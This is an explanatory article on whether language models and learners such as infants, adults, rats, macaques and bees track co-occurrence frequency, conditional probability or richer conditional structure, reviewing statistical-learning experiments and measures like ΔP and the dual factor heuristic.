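# Do language models learn conditional structure or only co-occurrence statistics?

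## What separates co-occurrence, conditional structure and statistical reasoning?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Large ones run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what a program can learn from predicting text. One view is that it records which words tend to occur together and produces fluent text by reproducing those patterns. The other is that predicting text well requires relations that no count of word pairs contains, such as which noun a verb belongs to, or how the start of a sentence changes which words are likely to follow a later word.

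Sceptics make claims of different strengths. David Leslie, quoted in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), says that the models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues against a more specific version, in which the model counts how often "dog" and "cat" each follow "The best pet is a" and turns the counts into probabilities. The best-known slogan, "stochastic parrots", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, and people still disagree about how much it claims. A commenter on the forum post *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* takes it to mean only that a model predicts the next item from the preceding context. That is a weaker claim than calling the model a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only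 on its present state.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, think that much of the scepticism rests on a bad inference. Language has structure that is not visible on the surface of word strings, and Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that string statistics cannot capture it. Language models are statistical and learn from strings, so sceptics conclude that they cannot have this structure. Futrell and Mahowald accept the premises but reject the conclusion. Children learn from sound, and nobody infers that they can represent only sound patterns. Bolhuis and colleagues, whom they are answering, call language models "useless for linguistics" partly because the models are probabilistic, but a probabilistic context-free grammar assigns probabilities to sentences and also builds them out of nested phrases. This counterexample shows only that a probabilistic model can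 have such structure. Futrell and Mahowald say that experiments are needed to find out whether a given language model has learned it.

Both critics and defenders of language models appeal to frequency. *Language Models Model Language* (2025), for example, defends the models by arguing that frequency is the organising principle of language, a view it takes from the linguist Mańczak. The terms "frequency", "co-occurrence" and "statistics" therefore need to be defined before any experiment can bear on the disagreement.

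### What a language model does

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are split more. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show a German title by Einstein whose twelve words become 27 tokens, including three for *Energieinhalt*.

Language models are trained mostly to predict the next token. Given a passage, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A learning procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. To generate text, a model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.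 In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the". Once "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Three more stages usually follow this pretraining: practice at following instructions, training towards answers that people prefer, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. A chatbot's success at a logic puzzle therefore doesn't clearly show what next-token prediction teaches by itself.

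Most of today's large models are transformers, a neural-network design introduced in 2017 for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. By the last layer, the vector at "for" in "So long and thanks for" can contain information from all five words, and the network converts it into probabilities for the next token. These probabilities can depend on the order of words and on combinations of them, but they can also rely on just a few frequent pairs.

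### Four measures from one table

Psychologists had to separate these statistics before language models became prominent, because a baby or a rat can also solve a task by more than one kind of counting. They use the term "statistical learning" for picking up regularities through exposure, without instruction. Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, recall that their group adapted the term from the title of a computational linguistics book by Eugene Charniak. Mathematicians use the same term for the theory of when a rule that fits a sample will also hold for new data from the same source. The infant experiments and the language model studies that borrowed their methods use the psychologists' sense.

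*What type of relationship is learned during visual statistical learning?* (Nazlı and de Lange, 2026) lays out the candidate statistics with a four-cell table. Suppose an observer sees 1,000 pairs, each made up of one item followed by another. A comes first in 50 pairs, and X follows it in 40 of them. B comes first in 500, and X follows it in 100. In the remaining 450 pairs, X comes second 60 times.

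| | X comes second | Something else comes second |
|---|---|---|
| **The cue comes first** | a (40 for A, 100 for B) | b (10 for A, 400 for B) |
| **Something else comes first** | c (160 for A, 100 for B) | d (790 for A, 400 for B) |

Joint probability, or co-occurrence frequency, is the share of all observations in which a cue A and an outcome X appear together. Conditional probability, P(X|A), is the share of observations containing A that also contain X. Psychologists call this transitional probability when the items occur in a sequence. Contingency (ΔP) is the probability of X when A is present minus its probability when A is absent. The dual factor heuristic is the square root of P(X|A) times P(A|X), so it is high only when A and X each predict the other.

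| Measure | Formula | A and X | B and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint probability | a/(a+b+c+d) | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Conditional probability of X | a/(a+b) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| ΔP | a/(a+b) − c/(c+d) | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Dual factor heuristic | a/√((a+b)(a+c)) | 0.40 | 0.32 |

B has a higher joint probability with X than A does, because B is so common, but it scores lower on the other three measures. X makes up 200 of the 1,000 second items, so an observer who missed the first item should expect X with probability 0.2. Seeing B leaves that probability unchanged, while seeing A raises it to 0.8. A learner that relies on co-occurrence frequency will therefore associate X with B, whereas one that relies on prediction will associate it with A.

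Unlike joint probability, conditional probability depends on direction. P(X|A) is 0.8, but P(A|X) is 40 out of 200, or 0.2. Perruchet and Peereman (2004) therefore treat forward and backward transitional probability as separate candidate measures in their survey of measures of association, which range from raw co-occurrence up to contingency.

ΔP depends on the d cell, which counts the cases where neither the cue nor the outcome occurs, and how many of these to include is often arbitrary. Adding 9,000 more pairs that contain none of A, B or X raises ΔP for B from 0 to 0.19, although nothing about what follows B has changed. Conditional probability and the dual factor heuristic do not change, since neither uses d.

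Real text contains the same reversals. Jurafsky and Martin give counts from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-advice system in Berkeley. "Want" follows "i" 827 times, and "food" follows "chinese" 82 times. But "i" occurs 2,533 times and "chinese" 158 times, so the conditional probability of "food" after "chinese" is 0.52, higher than the 0.33 for "want" after "i". The ranking reverses again when the first word is predicted from the second, because "i" comes before 89% of the occurrences of "want" and "chinese" before less than 8% of those of "food".

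Experimenters can use a reversal like this to separate the two statistics. In *Different levels of statistical learning*, a 2019 study of human sequence learning, one type of trial has the more frequent combinations and another has the higher conditional probabilities, so the two statistics predict opposite results. The alternative is a frequency-balanced design, where the test items occur equally often and differ only in conditional probability. According to Aslin and Saffran, experiments with syllables have shown that people track transitional probabilities and can also use pair frequencies.

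Authors use these terms differently, which explains some apparent disagreements. *Statistical Learning* (Saffran, 2024) lists frequencies of co-occurrence and probabilities of co-occurrence as different regularities; Leslie's phrase "probabilities of their co-occurrence" could mean either. *Structuring the World* (Tabas, Fiser and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "joint probability" for the 100% probability that shape A is to the left of shape B in scenes that contain both. By the formulas above, this is a conditional probability because it takes the presence of both shapes as given.

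### From pairs to sentences

The contrast between joint and conditional probability is sharp for pairs. For whole sentences it collapses. The joint probability of A and X is the probability of A times the conditional probability of X given A: 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The chain rule of probability extends this to a string of any length:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=P(w_1)\,P(w_2\mid w_1)\,P(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)\cdots P(w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

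Each factor on the right is the probability of the next word given all the words before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the joint probability of the sentence, and dividing the probability of a string by the probability of the same string without its last word gives the conditional probability of that word. A learner with either the full joint distribution over English sentences or all the conditionals would therefore have both. Because the joint distribution includes every regularity that appears in sentences, however complex, such a learner would also know a great deal.

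Nobody can get that distribution by counting. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small, because people keep producing new sentences, and the count for a new sentence is zero. Older n-gram models (an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens) dealt with this by using only the last few tokens of the history. A bigram, or two-word, model continuing "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" uses only "beautifully". It assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the last word is known, the earlier ones give no more information about the next. The model therefore ignores "The water of Walden Pond", which provides most of the reason to expect "blue" rather than "dressed".

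A table of longer token sequences captures order and context only for the strings it contains. The infini-gram project, for example, allows sequences of any length over a collection of 5 trillion tokens, but it has to fall back on a shorter match when a string is new. A serious test of a language model therefore uses sentences, or combinations of tokens, that were absent from its training text.

The remaining dispute is whether a learner has only counts of pairs and short sequences, or also has conditional structure. In conditional structure, what one element predicts depends on which other elements are present, how they are arranged or what kind of element it is.

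Pair counts can miss such a dependency completely. Suppose a light comes on when a tone or a click sounds alone, and stays off when both sound or neither does, with all four situations equally common. The light comes on in half the trials with the tone and half the trials without it, so ΔP is 0. The same is true for the click, and the two sounds are independent of each other. No pair of events shows any association, but the light can be predicted without error from the two sounds together.

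Token order can also separate conditional structure from co-occurrence. *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial language of seven-token strings designed to do this. A and B are categories of 20 tokens each. Some strings contain the run BAA and, somewhere outside it, a token of category M, while others contain the run ABA and a token of category N. Random filler takes up the remaining positions. Both runs have two A's and one B, so M and N co-occur with the same categories, and only the order within the run determines which of them appears. Enough other strings contain both M and N to make the two independent of each other (each is in 40% of all strings, and both are in 16%).

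The balance holds for counts of which tokens share a string, but it is slightly off for counts of adjacent pairs. An M directly before its run is followed by a B, while an N in that position is followed by an A. By the stated procedure, this should occur in about a fifth of the strings with a run, so counts of adjacent pairs would reveal part of the difference. A claim that pair counts cannot reveal some dependency therefore needs to specify how the pairs are counted.

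The remaining case is dependencies between categories. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses an artificial language in which every core string is built from four categories, M, N, P and Q, and each subgroup of P tokens goes with one subgroup of Q tokens. A learner that has learned this grouping can expect a particular P and Q to occur together even if it has never seen that pair, whereas a count of past co-occurrences would give the pair zero. English has similar regularities. For example, the word after "to" is usually a verb, including verbs that a reader has seen only once.

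### From learning to reasoning

Statistical reasoning is the use of probabilities or conditional relations to draw conclusions about cases one has not observed. Placì, Eckert and colleagues (2018), in *Long-tailed macaques (Macaca fascicularis) can use simple heuristics*, tested it with food. An experimenter drew one item from each of two transparent buckets, keeping each item hidden in a fist, and the monkey chose a fist. In one condition, the first bucket held 12 grapes and 3 pieces of monkey chow, and the second held 100 grapes and 400 pieces of chow. The second bucket had more grapes, but the chance of drawing one from it was 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the first, the same figures as for B and A above. To choose well, the monkey had to use the proportions in the buckets to form an expectation about the hidden items. As a group, these macaques did not do so.

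The quarrel over language models thus contains three questions, which experiments can take up separately:

1. Does the learner go beyond pair frequency?
2. Does it learn conditional structure?
3. Can it reason with what it has learned?

A bigram model illustrates the gap between co-occurrence and conditional structure. It goes beyond pair frequency by dividing each pair count by the count of the first word. It therefore ranks "food" after "chinese" above "want" after "i", even though "i want" occurs ten times as often as "chinese food". But its predictions depend only on the last word, so it can't use the order or combination of earlier words. An animal or a network that tracks transitional probabilities may be doing no more than this.

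Nor does good prediction bring reasoning with it. Take a learner that correctly expects X with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. It now comes across an X and has to work out what came before. A is the tempting answer, but A is rare. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(A\mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(X)}=\frac{0.8\times 0.05}{0.2}=0.2$$

and the same calculation for B gives 0.5. B is the better guess. A learner can have every number in this formula and never combine them, because predicting forwards does not call for it. Questions about what would happen if someone removed A from the stream go further still, since they need assumptions about causes that the counts alone do not supply.

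Failure at reasoning is also hard to interpret. *Long-tailed macaques extract statistical information from repeated types of events* (2019) found that macaques of the same species did use statistical information when they received it through repeated events, so the format of the bucket task may explain the failure. *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences* (2022) attributes part of the gap between competent infants and error-prone adults to a similar difference, because infants experience the statistics while adults often get a description of them. A word problem full of percentages is also a description, so a language model that fails to solve it may still have learned the corresponding regularities from its training text.

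Success on a task is also inconclusive because, as Tabas and colleagues stress, very different algorithms can produce the same learning performance. A chatbot that solves a textbook exercise in Bayes' rule may have worked out the answer, or the exercise may have been in its training data. Using a new story with new numbers makes the second explanation less likely, but it does not show which calculation the model carried out.

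## Which of these statistics do human infants and adults learn?

Speakers rarely pause between words, so an infant has to work out where each word ends. Conditional probability can help with this. In "pretty baby", the syllable "pre" predicts "ty" fairly well, but "ty" predicts "ba" poorly because many different words can follow "pretty". Pair frequency can also help, since "pre-ty" is probably a more common pair than "ty-ba". An infant who finds the words could therefore be using either statistic.

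### Finding words in a stream of syllables

In *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) played 24 infants two minutes of synthetic speech. The speech consisted of four invented words, such as "pabiku" and "tibudo", repeated in random order with no pauses or changes of stress. The infants then heard two of the words and two part-words, one at a time. A part-word combined the last syllable of one word with the first two of another, so it had occurred in the speech whenever the second word followed the first. Each word or part-word repeated for as long as the infant kept looking at a blinking light. On average, the infants listened to words for 6.77 seconds and to part-words for 7.60 seconds.

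The infants could tell words from part-words, but the experiment doesn't show how. Within a word, each syllable predicted the next with a transitional probability of 1.0. At a word boundary the probability was 0.33, because any of the three other words could follow. But the infants had heard each word 45 times and each part-word only about 15 times. Every syllable occurred 45 times, so the transitional probability of a pair was its count divided by 45. Ranking the pairs by frequency therefore gave the same order as ranking them by transitional probability, and the infants could have used either.

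Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998), in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, separated conditional probability from co-occurrence frequency by using test items that infants had heard equally often. Thirty infants heard 270 words in three minutes, with two words occurring 45 times each and two others 90 times each. The test items were the two rare words and part-words that spanned the boundary between the two common words. Each common word followed the other 45 times, so the infants had heard the part-words exactly as often as the rare words.

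| Test string | Times heard | Counts of its two syllable pairs | Transitional probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word, 1996 | 45 | 45 and 45 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Part-word, 1996 | about 15 | about 15 and 45 | 0.33 and 1.0 |
| Word, 1998 | 45 | 45 and 45 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Part-word, 1998 | 45 | 45 and 90 | 0.5 and 1.0 |

The infants listened to words for 6.78 seconds and to part-words for 7.36 seconds. This difference cannot be due to how often they had heard the whole strings.

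The last row of the table shows a remaining confound. The second syllable pair in each part-word came from a common word, so the infants had heard it 90 times, twice as often as any pair in the test words. An infant who simply counted pairs would have found the part-words more familiar. In another experiment from the 1996 paper, infants listened for 8.85 seconds to strings whose syllable pairs had never occurred and 7.97 seconds to words, which suggests that they listen longer to what is less familiar. If the same preference held in 1998, counting pairs should have made the infants listen longer to the words, but they listened longer to the part-words. That assumption is plausible, since the infants in 1998 heard the stream for longer and preferences for novelty tend to grow with exposure.

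The design rules out raw co-occurrence as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that infants used forward transitional probability. At the boundary inside a part-word, the backward probability was also 0.5, because the first syllable of one common word came after the last syllable of the other in 45 of its 90 occurrences. In *Learning at a distance*, Newport and Aslin (2004) accept that the infants may have computed a related statistic, such as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one item reduces uncertainty about another. They claim that learners track how consistently syllables occur together in a particular order, relative to how common each syllable is.

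### Shapes in scenes and sequences

Studies of vision give similar results. In *Unsupervised Statistical Learning of Higher-Order Spatial Structures from Visual Scenes*, Fiser and Aslin (2001) showed adults scenes containing several shapes, some of which always appeared in the same arrangement. Without being told what to look for, the adults learned how common single shapes were, where shapes tended to appear, which pairs recurred and how well one shape predicted another. They learned these statistics in parallel, so sensitivity to conditional probability did not replace sensitivity to frequency.

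In one experiment in *Statistical learning of new visual feature combinations by infants* (2002), Fiser and Aslin tested nine-month-olds on fixed pairs of shapes and accidental pairs that the infants had seen equally often. The infants looked longer at the fixed pairs, whose shapes predicted each other better. In the syllable experiments, by contrast, infants listened longer to the less predictable strings. A difference in looking or listening time therefore shows that infants can tell two items apart, but not which one they find familiar. Experimenters have to establish which item is familiar separately for each procedure, as they did in the syllable experiments by testing strings the infants had never heard.

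An experiment that holds frequency constant also can't show how much infants use frequency when it varies. In *Sequence learning in infancy*, Marcovitch and Lewkowicz (2009) therefore varied both the frequency and the predictability of pairs in a sequence of coloured shapes shown to 96 infants. B and D each followed shape A half the time, and AB and AD each made up 40% of the pairs. D always followed C and F always followed E, but CD and EF each made up only 10% of the pairs. AB was therefore more frequent than CD but less predictable.

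During the test, the infants saw AB, CD and two control pairs, FE and AF, which had occurred rarely or never. Looking longer at the controls than at AB would suggest that they had learned pair frequency, and looking longer at the controls than at CD would suggest that they had learned conditional probability.

| Age | Looked longer at controls than at AB | Looked longer at controls than at CD |
|---|---|---|
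| 2.5 months | 53% | 53% |
| 4.5 months | 67% | 76% |
| 8.5 months | 81% | 65% |

Both differences were significant in the two older groups, and neither was significant in the youngest. Marcovitch and Lewkowicz conclude that infants track both statistics independently by 4.5 months. Their comparisons don't fully support "independently", because an infant who learned only one of the statistics could have passed both tests. AB and CD each exceeded the controls on both statistics. AB was frequent but also had a conditional probability of 0.5, and CD was predictable but the infants had also seen it before.

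Younger infants have succeeded on an easier task. *Statistical Learning Across Development*, a review, describes a 2002 experiment by Kirkham and colleagues in which two-month-olds distinguished a sequence of shape pairs from the same shapes in random order. Frequency and conditional probability were correlated in that sequence, as they were in the 1996 syllable stream, and Marcovitch and Lewkowicz suggest that the two-month-olds may have benefited from having both cues.

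### Dependencies between separated items

Language also contains dependencies between items that are not next to each other. A verb can agree with a subject many words earlier, and Hebrew and Arabic build related words by putting different vowels between the same consonants. Newport and Aslin tested whether adults learn such patterns from exposure. In their artificial language, the first syllable of each word always predicted the third, while any of four syllables could come between them. The words beginning with "ba", for example, were "badite", "bakute", "batote" and "bapate". Neighbouring syllables predicted each other with probabilities of only 0.20 to 0.25 throughout the speech stream.

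After 21 minutes of listening, 24 students had to choose between words and strings that broke the frame, such as "bakudo". They chose correctly 47.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. Newport and Aslin then ran eight more experiments with smaller languages, longer exposure and different sounds, and found no consistent learning. One participant who listened for ten days scored 48%.

The adults did much better when the dependency was between consonants separated by varying vowels, or between vowels separated by varying consonants. Adults could therefore learn a probability of 1.0 between separated sounds for some kinds of sound but apparently not for others. Newport and Aslin point out that the learnable patterns are also the ones common in the world's languages. They suggest that limits on what people can compute may have helped shape languages, though adults' experience with language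 could also affect which patterns they notice.

Gómez (2002) found that both adults and infants can learn dependencies between separated syllables when there are pauses between the three-syllable strings, although only under some conditions. Pauses make this easier because the learner knows where each string starts and has few syllables to compare. In a continuous stream, the learner would have to consider syllables one apart, two apart and so on, and the number of possible relations grows quickly.

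Marcus and colleagues (1999) tested seven-month-olds without using familiar syllable pairs. They found that the infants could learn a pattern such as ABA, in which the third syllable repeats the first, and distinguish it from ABB. Aslin and Saffran note that infants in this and many later studies applied what they had learned to strings they had not heard. Counts of particular syllable pairs can't explain this, so the infants must have learned something about sameness or position. Aslin and Saffran add that learners generalise broadly after hearing many different examples of a pattern and cautiously after hearing few.

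Adults can similarly carry over a spatial pattern to new shapes. Tabas and colleagues describe work in which people saw scenes built from horizontal pairs of shapes, then scenes built from new shapes. Those who had learned the first set well learned new horizontal pairs more easily than other arrangements. Weaker learners at first did worse on horizontal pairs, but after sleep they showed the same advantage as the stronger learners.

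### Probabilities, chunks or associations?

An infant's behaviour can follow conditional probability without the infant calculating it. Newport and Aslin estimate that to learn the whole of the simplest language in the syllable experiments, an infant would have to track 20 transitional probabilities while hearing more than four syllables a second. Two rival accounts explain the results without this calculation.

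According to chunking accounts, learners take in a few items at a time and store them as a unit. Units that recur grow stronger, and the rest fade. This can explain the 1998 result even though the test strings were equally frequent. Once an infant has stored the two common words as units, it hears them in sequence as one word followed by another, so the part-word that spans them has little chance to become a unit.

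Associative accounts need only links that strengthen and weaken. Suppose that the link between A and B has a strength *w* between 0 and 1. Whenever B follows A, *w* moves a small fixed fraction of the way towards 1. Whenever A occurs without B, it moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. If *a* is the number of times B follows A and *b* the number of times something else follows A, the gains and losses balance when

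$$a(1-w)=b\,w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{a}{a+b}=P(B\mid A)$$

The strength settles near the conditional probability, although the learner has neither counted nor divided anything.

The link becomes sensitive to both directions if it also weakens when B occurs without A. Lazartigues, Mathy and Lavigne (2021) describe this type of learning at synapses, the connections between neurons, in *Statistical learning of unbalanced exclusive-or temporal sequences in humans*. If B occurs without A *c* times, the balance point becomes *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*). In the 1998 stream, this gives a strength of 1 between neighbouring syllables of a word and 0.33 at the boundary inside each part-word, so this rule predicts the infants' result as well.

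Experimenters can distinguish between the accounts using phantom words, which are strings that never occur but consist entirely of pairs that do. If the words are ABC and DBF, then ABF is a phantom word. AB and BF are both familiar, and the transitional probabilities in ABF are as high as those in the real words. A learner who stores only transitional probabilities should therefore accept ABF as readily as ABC, while one who stores whole chunks should prefer ABC.

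Endress and Langus (2017), whose experiments Lazartigues and colleagues summarise, tested adults on streams of visual items. After a continuous stream, participants preferred real words to part-words but not to phantom words, as the transitional probability account predicts. After a stream with blanks between the words, they preferred real words to phantom words, as chunking predicts. Endress and Langus noted that participants might have rejected part-words because these, unlike phantom words, began and ended with the wrong items. Experiments with syllables have also given different results for speakers of different languages. The continuous-stream result is therefore only weak evidence for the transitional probability account.

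Results for embedded pairs, which are pairs within a larger group, support the opposite conclusion. If three shapes always appear together, any two of them also predict each other perfectly, so someone who has learned pair probabilities should recognise a pair just as well as the triplet. Someone who has stored the triplet as one unit might not recognise the pair. In the experiments that Tabas and colleagues review, adults and infants became sensitive to the larger chunks first and to the pairs inside them later, if at all. Honeybees in the same kind of task learned single shapes and then pairs, but showed no sign of having learned conditional probabilities.

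A probabilistic chunking model by Orbán and colleagues best fits the human data from such scenes. It treats the scenes as generated by a hidden inventory of chunks and finds the inventory that makes the observed scenes most probable. According to Tabas and colleagues, once the embedded pairs are included, it fits better than models that count items or associate them in pairs. Because the model combines probability with chunking, it shows that computing probabilities and storing chunks are not strict alternatives. A learner can use conditional probabilities to decide what to store as a chunk.

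### Forward prediction, backward prediction or both

Nazlı and de Lange asked whether conditional probability, ΔP or the dual factor heuristic best predicts how much adults learn about a pair of objects. The dual factor heuristic combines forward and backward conditional probability. They ran two online experiments with 100 adults each. On every trial, people saw one everyday object and then another, for half a second each, and judged whether both belonged to the same category, electronic or non-electronic. Nobody told them that the first object, the cue, predicted the second, the outcome. After 336 training trials, they took a test in which the expected outcome appeared only half of the time. Nazlı and de Lange measured learning by how much faster people responded to expected outcomes than to unexpected ones.

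Within each experiment, all the pairs appeared equally often during training, except for one pair in the second. Pair frequency therefore predicts equal learning for nearly all of them. The table gives the other measures and the strength *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*) that the two-way association rule above would produce.

| Relation between cue and outcome | Forward probability | Backward probability | ΔP | Dual factor heuristic | Association | Faster by |
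|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1* | | | | | | |
| One cue, one outcome | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 37 ms |
| Three cues share one outcome | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 48 ms |
| One cue has three outcomes | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 56 ms |
| *Experiment 2* | | | | | | |
| Cue has two outcomes: the common one | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 49 ms |
| Cue has two outcomes: the rare one (half the exposure) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 33 ms |
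| Cue has one outcome, shared with three other cues | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 28 ms |
| Cue has four outcomes: one that no other cue shares | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 39 ms |
| Cue has four outcomes: one shared with three other cues | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 19 ms |

In the first experiment, the crucial comparison was between three cues sharing an outcome and one cue having three outcomes. Forward probability and ΔP both predict much more learning when the cues share an outcome, while the dual factor heuristic predicts no difference. The benefits were 48 and 56 milliseconds (the paper's results and discussion assign these figures to opposite conditions), and the difference was not significant. But the evidence that the conditions were equal is weak. With a Bayes factor of 0.57, the data were only about 1.75 times as likely if the conditions were equal as if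 they differed. The pair with a perfect one-to-one relation gave the smallest benefit, which none of the measures predicts. Nazlı and de Lange speculate that the test disrupted this pair most because it had been the most predictable during training.

The second experiment is much stronger because it compared two kinds of cue-outcome pair that the measures rank in opposite orders. In the first kind, the cue has only one outcome, which also follows three other cues. In the second, the cue has two outcomes, and the pair contains the more common one. Forward probability and ΔP are higher for the first kind, and the dual factor heuristic is higher for the second. People gained 28 milliseconds from the first and 49 from the second, with a Bayes factor of about 3,570 in favour of a difference.

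Forward conditional probability alone therefore does not explain what these adults learned. But the results don't show that they used the dual factor heuristic, because the association rule predicts the same order of conditions in both experiments. Backward probability alone, which Nazlı and de Lange did not test as a rival explanation, also accounts for much of the pattern. In the second experiment, the three outcomes that followed only one cue gave benefits of 33 to 49 milliseconds, while the two shared outcomes gave 19 and 28. The task may have encouraged people to think back from outcome to cue, since they had to compare each outcome with the cue they had just seen.

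### Predicting the next action

Observers can also divide up a continuous stream of human action by noticing which small movements regularly follow each other. But people may use different statistics when they perform actions than when they watch them. Lazartigues and colleagues had 38 students touch red dots as they appeared on a screen, three dots to a sequence, for 400 sequences. There were only four different sequences, shown here with letters for the dots' positions.

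| Sequence | Share of trials | Probability of second dot given first | Probability of third dot given second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| A, E, F | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| D, B, F | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| D, E, C | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Two of the steps to the second dot, A to E and D to B, were equally common, but D predicted B better than A predicted E. With practice, people became faster at the step from D to B, and eventually made it faster than the step from A to B, which was more common (40% of trials against 25%) but less predictable (a conditional probability of 0.62 against 0.71). Conditional probability therefore influenced their movements more than pair frequency did.

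Predicting the third dot requires more than the transitional probability between neighbours. After B, the dot appeared at C if the sequence had started at A, and at F if it had started at D. After E, the reverse was true. The first two dots determine the third only in combination, which makes this an exclusive-or, like the light that comes on for a tone or a click but not for both.

After the 400 trials, Lazartigues and colleagues swapped the third dots so that, for example, A, B, C became A, B, F. Each step from one dot to the next was still familiar, and only the combinations of three were new. People took longer to reach the third dot, which suggests they had learned how the first two dots jointly predicted it.

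Because the sequences were not equally common, someone who used only pairs of dots could also have slowed down somewhat after the swap. If the opening pairs kept their frequencies, the average probability of the correct third dot given just one of the earlier dots fell from 0.55 to 0.45. But that person should have sped up on the sequence that began with D and E, because its new ending, F, had been the usual third dot after D and also after E. Response times for that sequence did not change reliably, though each participant had only about four such trials per block. Four equally common sequences would give a cleaner test, because no single earlier dot would then help predict the third.

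People were also slowest to reach the third dot in that rarest sequence during training, even though its first two dots predicted the third perfectly. Lazartigues and colleagues suggest that a weak link between neighbouring dots can prevent people from learning the combination. A statistical model that used transitional probability fitted the times better than one that used frequency. But this sequence had the lowest value on both measures, and participants saw it only 40 times, so they may have needed more practice.

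If people learn the combination, links between pairs of items are not enough to explain it. Lazartigues and colleagues point out that the standard synaptic rule can make B more active after A, but cannot make C depend on A and B jointly. Brain models that reproduce this learning add neurons that respond to combinations of items, or let activity at one synapse change the effect of another.

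## Do other animals learn conditional relations or only co-occurrence?

In 2005, Juan Toro and Josep Trobalón gave rats a version of the infant test that separated conditional probability from frequency. As in the infant test, part-words that spanned two common words occurred exactly as often as the rare words. They then measured how the rats responded to single strings.

| Strings compared | How often the rats had heard them | Transitional probabilities | Average response |
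|---|---|---|---|
| Words and part-words | Equally often | Higher in the words | 0.426 and 0.408 |
| Frequent and rare words | Frequent words more often | The same | 0.514 and 0.406 |

The rats responded differently to strings that differed in frequency, but alike to strings that differed only in transitional probability. In *Structured Sequence Learning*, a review of such experiments across species, Petkov and ten Cate (2019) conclude that rats, unlike infants, relied mainly on how often syllables occurred together. The similar responses are some evidence that the rats did not use transitional probability, because the same procedure detected the effect of frequency.

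All the syllables in a part-word came from frequent words, so a rat that counted single syllables should have responded to part-words as it did to frequent words. The rats instead responded to them as they did to rare words, which suggests that they were counting longer runs of syllables.

Toro and Trobalón found no sign that rats learned dependencies between separated syllables. But Petkov and ten Cate describe a later study in which rats learned such dependencies between consonants and between vowels. Humans given the same strings learned them only between vowels. A single negative result in rats is therefore weak evidence of what they can't learn.

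### Bees and people looking at the same shapes

In *Different mechanisms underlie implicit visual statistical learning in honey bees and humans*, Avarguès-Weber, Finke and colleagues (2020) showed honeybees and human adults the same scenes of several shapes, without training either to look for particular arrangements. They tested whether the bees and humans had learned three statistics: how often a single shape appeared, how often two shapes appeared together in a certain arrangement, and how well one shape predicted the other.

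The second and third come apart when shapes also appear without their partners. Suppose A and B are side by side in 20 scenes and appear in no others. C and D are also side by side in 20 scenes, but each appears without the other in 20 more. The two pairs are equally frequent, yet A predicts B with a probability of 1 and C predicts D with a probability of only 0.5. (C is also twice as common as A, which is why the frequency of single shapes needs its own test.)

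The bees were first sensitive to how often single shapes appeared. With more experience, they lost this sensitivity and came to rely on how often shapes appeared together. They never showed any sensitivity to how well one shape predicted another. The human adults learned all three statistics. Tabas and colleagues add that human infants learn which shapes predict each other but, like the experienced bees, show no sensitivity to the frequency of single shapes.

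A model that stores fragments of scenes and counts how often each has occurred was enough to reproduce the bees' behavior, but the human results again required a probabilistic chunking model. The chunking model favors treating A and B as one chunk, since a single chunk explains why neither shape ever appears alone, while the fragment counter scores AB and CD the same.

Avarguès-Weber and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to predictive information might be one of the foundations of higher cognition in humans. Their comparison of bees with people can't show that only humans have it, because many other animals are much more closely related to us than bees are. The counting method also didn't put the bees at much of a disadvantage in this task. According to Tabas and colleagues, they generalised to new situations as successfully as the humans did.

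### Passive exposure in other species

Most experiments on other species can't show whether the animals learned conditional relations or only co-occurrence, because the more predictable strings were also the more frequent ones. Cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, distinguished words from part-words in the stream used in the original infant experiment, which has this problem. In zebra finches, neurons in the auditory forebrain responded differently to "words" made of tones than to part-words, and trained birds recognised triplets of song elements better than part-words if short silences had marked the triplets off. Petkov and ten Cate conclude that neither finch result shows whether the birds used predictability or frequency.

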